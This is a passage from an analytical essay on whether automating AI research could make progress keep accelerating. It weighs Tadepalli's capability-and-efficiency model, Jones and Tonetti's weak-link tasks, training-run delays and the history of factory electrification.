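Companies could measure directly how their research progress depends on labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing what they achieve. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour. A survey would be cheaper still, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

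Running AI researchers also uses chips that could run experiments. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of its research computing used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

### Capability and efficiency

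Tadepalli leaves out experiments and asks when AI labour can take over from human labour. He divides AI research into many tasks, such as writing code, fixing a failed training run or choosing what to try next. AI can do some of them and only people can do the rest. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. All the tasks are necessary, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. He sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61.

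The table uses his formula to show how much research gets done, compared with what the human researchers would do alone. Each column has a different amount of AI labour per human researcher.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 1 AI worker per person | 100 per person | 10,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2 | 68 | 315 |
| 99% | 2 | 101 | 7,800 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, going from 100 AI workers per person to 10,000 achieves almost nothing, because the work still has to wait for people to finish the other half. Amdahl's law is the extreme case of this limit, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero. When there is only one AI worker per person, raising the share of tasks AI does from 50% to 99% also achieves nothing, because the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

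When computing power and the number of people are fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough. Tadepalli calculates a separate value of r for each, and the lower value determines whether progress keeps accelerating in the long run.

He divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 in natural logarithms, so the ratio is 1.07.

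Estimating capability takes more steps, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's tests, which measure an AI system's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

1. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 a year in natural logarithms.
2. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power, so software alone contributes about 0.89.
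3. Long tasks are rarer than short ones. From the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The share that needs people therefore shrinks at a rate of 1.31 × 0.89, or about 1.16 a year.
4. As people's share of the tasks shrinks, they can concentrate on what is left, and plentiful work on the other tasks partly makes up for any shortage. This raises the limit on total research at a rate of 1.16 ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about 3 a year.
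5. Dividing by the growth of research staff, 0.86, gives about 3.5. Without rounding along the way, his figure is 3.45.

Both values are above 1, but the 95% ranges are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew the uncertain numbers at random 200,000 times and got an explosion in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7% neither did.

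The 49% depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for his inputs and, as he says, is not a probability. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower value in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than learning everything else in the calculation would. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

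His figure for efficiency progress combines four estimates that, used individually, would give values of r from 0.1 to 1.4. The highest is based on the cost of running AI systems at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Running costs are the most relevant measure here, but this estimate covers only a small set of openly available models over about a year and a half.

Tadepalli also counts only people as research effort, although the companies' computing power for experiments was growing even faster. If we use the growth rate of 1.15 that Ho and Whitfill calculated from OpenAI's staff and computing power together, r for efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.8. This lower figure still doesn't correct for what happens when computing power stops growing. I therefore think the 49% is more likely too high than too low for an AI company with fixed hardware, at least if experiments matter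 as much as companies' spending suggests.

The capability figure looks safer, but it relies on METR's tasks being typical of AI research. They are mostly self-contained pieces of work that evaluators can time and score. If real research contains many more long tasks, AI takes over a smaller share of the remaining work with each doubling of the horizon. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range for this share, r for capability falls to about 1.4. It falls by about as much if the elasticity between tasks is zero. Either change alone leaves r above 1, but together they lower it to about 0.5. The calculation also assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. Deciding which idea to pursue may take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well.

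The model leaves out some things that would make an explosion more likely. In the model, an AI with better research judgement than any human counts only as a more efficient worker, and AI never takes over every task. Tadepalli says that studying full automation, which some experts expect within a few years, would require a different model.

### Tasks that stay with people

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, study the same kind of limit across the American economy. They call tasks *weak links* when output depends on all of them and the scarcest holds back the rest. In research, for example, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

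Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 throughout, which makes the gains from doing only some tasks perfectly small. If software, which is about 2% of the economy, became infinitely productive, output would rise by less than 1%. If AI became infinitely productive at the work people could do remotely at a computer, roughly a third of all work, output would rise by a little under 20%. Even infinite productivity in 95% of the economy would raise output only about 3.6-fold. After that, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

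In these calculations, everyone stays in their old job. If workers were spread evenly over all tasks at first and then all moved to the remaining 5%, each of those tasks would get 20 times as much labour, and output would rise about 72-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Tadepalli's model includes such a move, which is one reason his limits are so much higher. An AI company could probably reassign its researchers quickly, but retraining most of a country's workforce as nurses and electricians would take many years.

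Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if machines had kept improving at their actual rate after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity that they achieved by 2023. This historical estimate supports the idea that improving machines only at tasks they already do eventually stops producing much growth.

The 87% depends on unusual data. To find out when machines took over each task, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list an industry's tasks and estimate how automated each had become over the decades. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost growth is at least 57%. The direction seems right, but I wouldn't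 rely on the exact share.

In their projections, automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. If this continues at the pace typical of American business, economic growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

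These dates are weak evidence about how fast AI software could improve. Jones and Tonetti use the low returns to research that Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy, an r of about a third. The weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model also include all the physical and personal work that people do, whereas an AI company has far fewer kinds of tasks to automate. Their results are better evidence that a software explosion might take a long time to show up in the wider economy.

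How long the last human tasks would hold back AI research depends on how fast AI takes them over. Chan and colleagues cite a model of software and hardware research in which fast enough automation produces an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But they say we have no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks will matter.

### Training runs and other waiting

Some research takes time no matter how many researchers a company has. Ten one-week experiments take ten weeks if each depends on the result of the one before. Chan and colleagues think the most important delay is training, since a leading model can take three months or more to train. They found no direct evidence on how much this limits progress.

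In their own forecast, software efficiency doubles nine times in 17 months. Training time could matter as early as the third doubling, which takes less than three months. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, and so took at least three months, all nine would take about 29 months.

However, doublings don't have to line up with training runs. Even if a company could train only a limited number of new models a year, it could save up several improvements and use them all in the next run, so each new model would be a bigger step than the last. But the AI researchers would spend those three months working with the old model, which would delay the feedback loop.

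Chan and colleagues mention two ways to shorten the wait. A company can keep improving the same model through post-training instead of starting again, or it can use more efficient training methods to reach a given level of ability sooner. For example, once training is four times as efficient, a company can repeat an old three-month run in about three weeks, but the result is only a model like the old one. To get a much better model, it has to use at least some of the gain on more training, so it saves less time. Nobody knows how much either method can shorten the wait.

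Waiting for feedback will probably hold back some abilities more than others. Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, so companies increasingly have models learn from their own attempts at problems. A computer can check an answer in mathematics or programming within seconds, but checking one in biology may require growing cells for weeks. AI research is mostly programming, which makes it one of the easier fields to speed up, although the final test of a training method is still a long training run.

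### Why factories took decades to gain from electric motors

A company may have to reorganise its work before it benefits much from AI, as factories did with electric motors. David's *Computer and Dynamo* compares computers with the dynamo, an early electric generator, to explain why rapid innovation in computing had done so little for productivity. The better-known version, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, was published in 1990.

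New York and London had power stations by 1881, according to HNN's summary of David's argument. Yet *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* reports that at the turn of the century, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

The reason had a lot to do with how factories were built. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned heavy shafts near the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners stacked several floors around the engine to keep the machines close to it, and braced the walls to hold up the shafts. Materials had to be moved to wherever the machines were. To repair or rearrange one department, the owner often had to stop the whole plant.

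At first, manufacturers mostly fitted electric motors into this system. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe a halfway stage called *group drive*, in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy but kept much of the old layout. With *unit drive*, every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed the shafts, so manufacturers could build lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, likewise concludes that the energy savings mattered less than getting more output from the same workers and equipment.

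Most owners waited because tearing down a factory that still worked was rarely worthwhile. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as utilities built large power stations and connected them over wider areas. Electric motors supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it, but in the 1920s it grew more than 5% a year faster.

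Electricity was not the only cause of the faster productivity growth. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended, and that industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading. However, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Equipment also became more productive where factories had electrified more.

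AI companies seem to have started as the factory owners did, by fitting the new technology into work organised around people. A team that gets its code written in an hour but still meets once a week to choose experiments is like a factory that installed an electric motor but kept its old drive shafts. The team may get the full benefit only if it lets AI systems choose, run and check many experiments without waiting for a meeting. If so, small gains in the early years would be poor evidence that the eventual gains will be small, just as American factories in 1900 showed little sign of the gains that came in the 1920s.

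But AI companies can rebuild much faster. Electric motors took about 29 years to go from supplying under 5% of factory power to nearly 80%. According to figures that Chan and colleagues quote, the AI-written share of approved code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits to over 80% in 16 months. Research procedures consist largely of software and habits, so a company can change them without waiting for a building to wear out. AI systems can also help redesign the work, which electric motors couldn't do.

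Data centres are more like the old factories. They are expensive, take years to build, and keep running once their owners have paid for them. If AI research turned out to need a much larger share of a company's chips, for example, the company could move some from serving customers to running experiments within days, but it would have to wait for new ones.

We also can't infer from the factory example whether progress would keep accelerating. Better-arranged factories made more goods but did little to make the next improvement in electric motors easier to find. After a long delay, electrification produced a decade of very fast growth, much like the growth spurts that a fixed set of automated tasks can produce. That growth would have looked the same whether r for electric motors was above or below 1.
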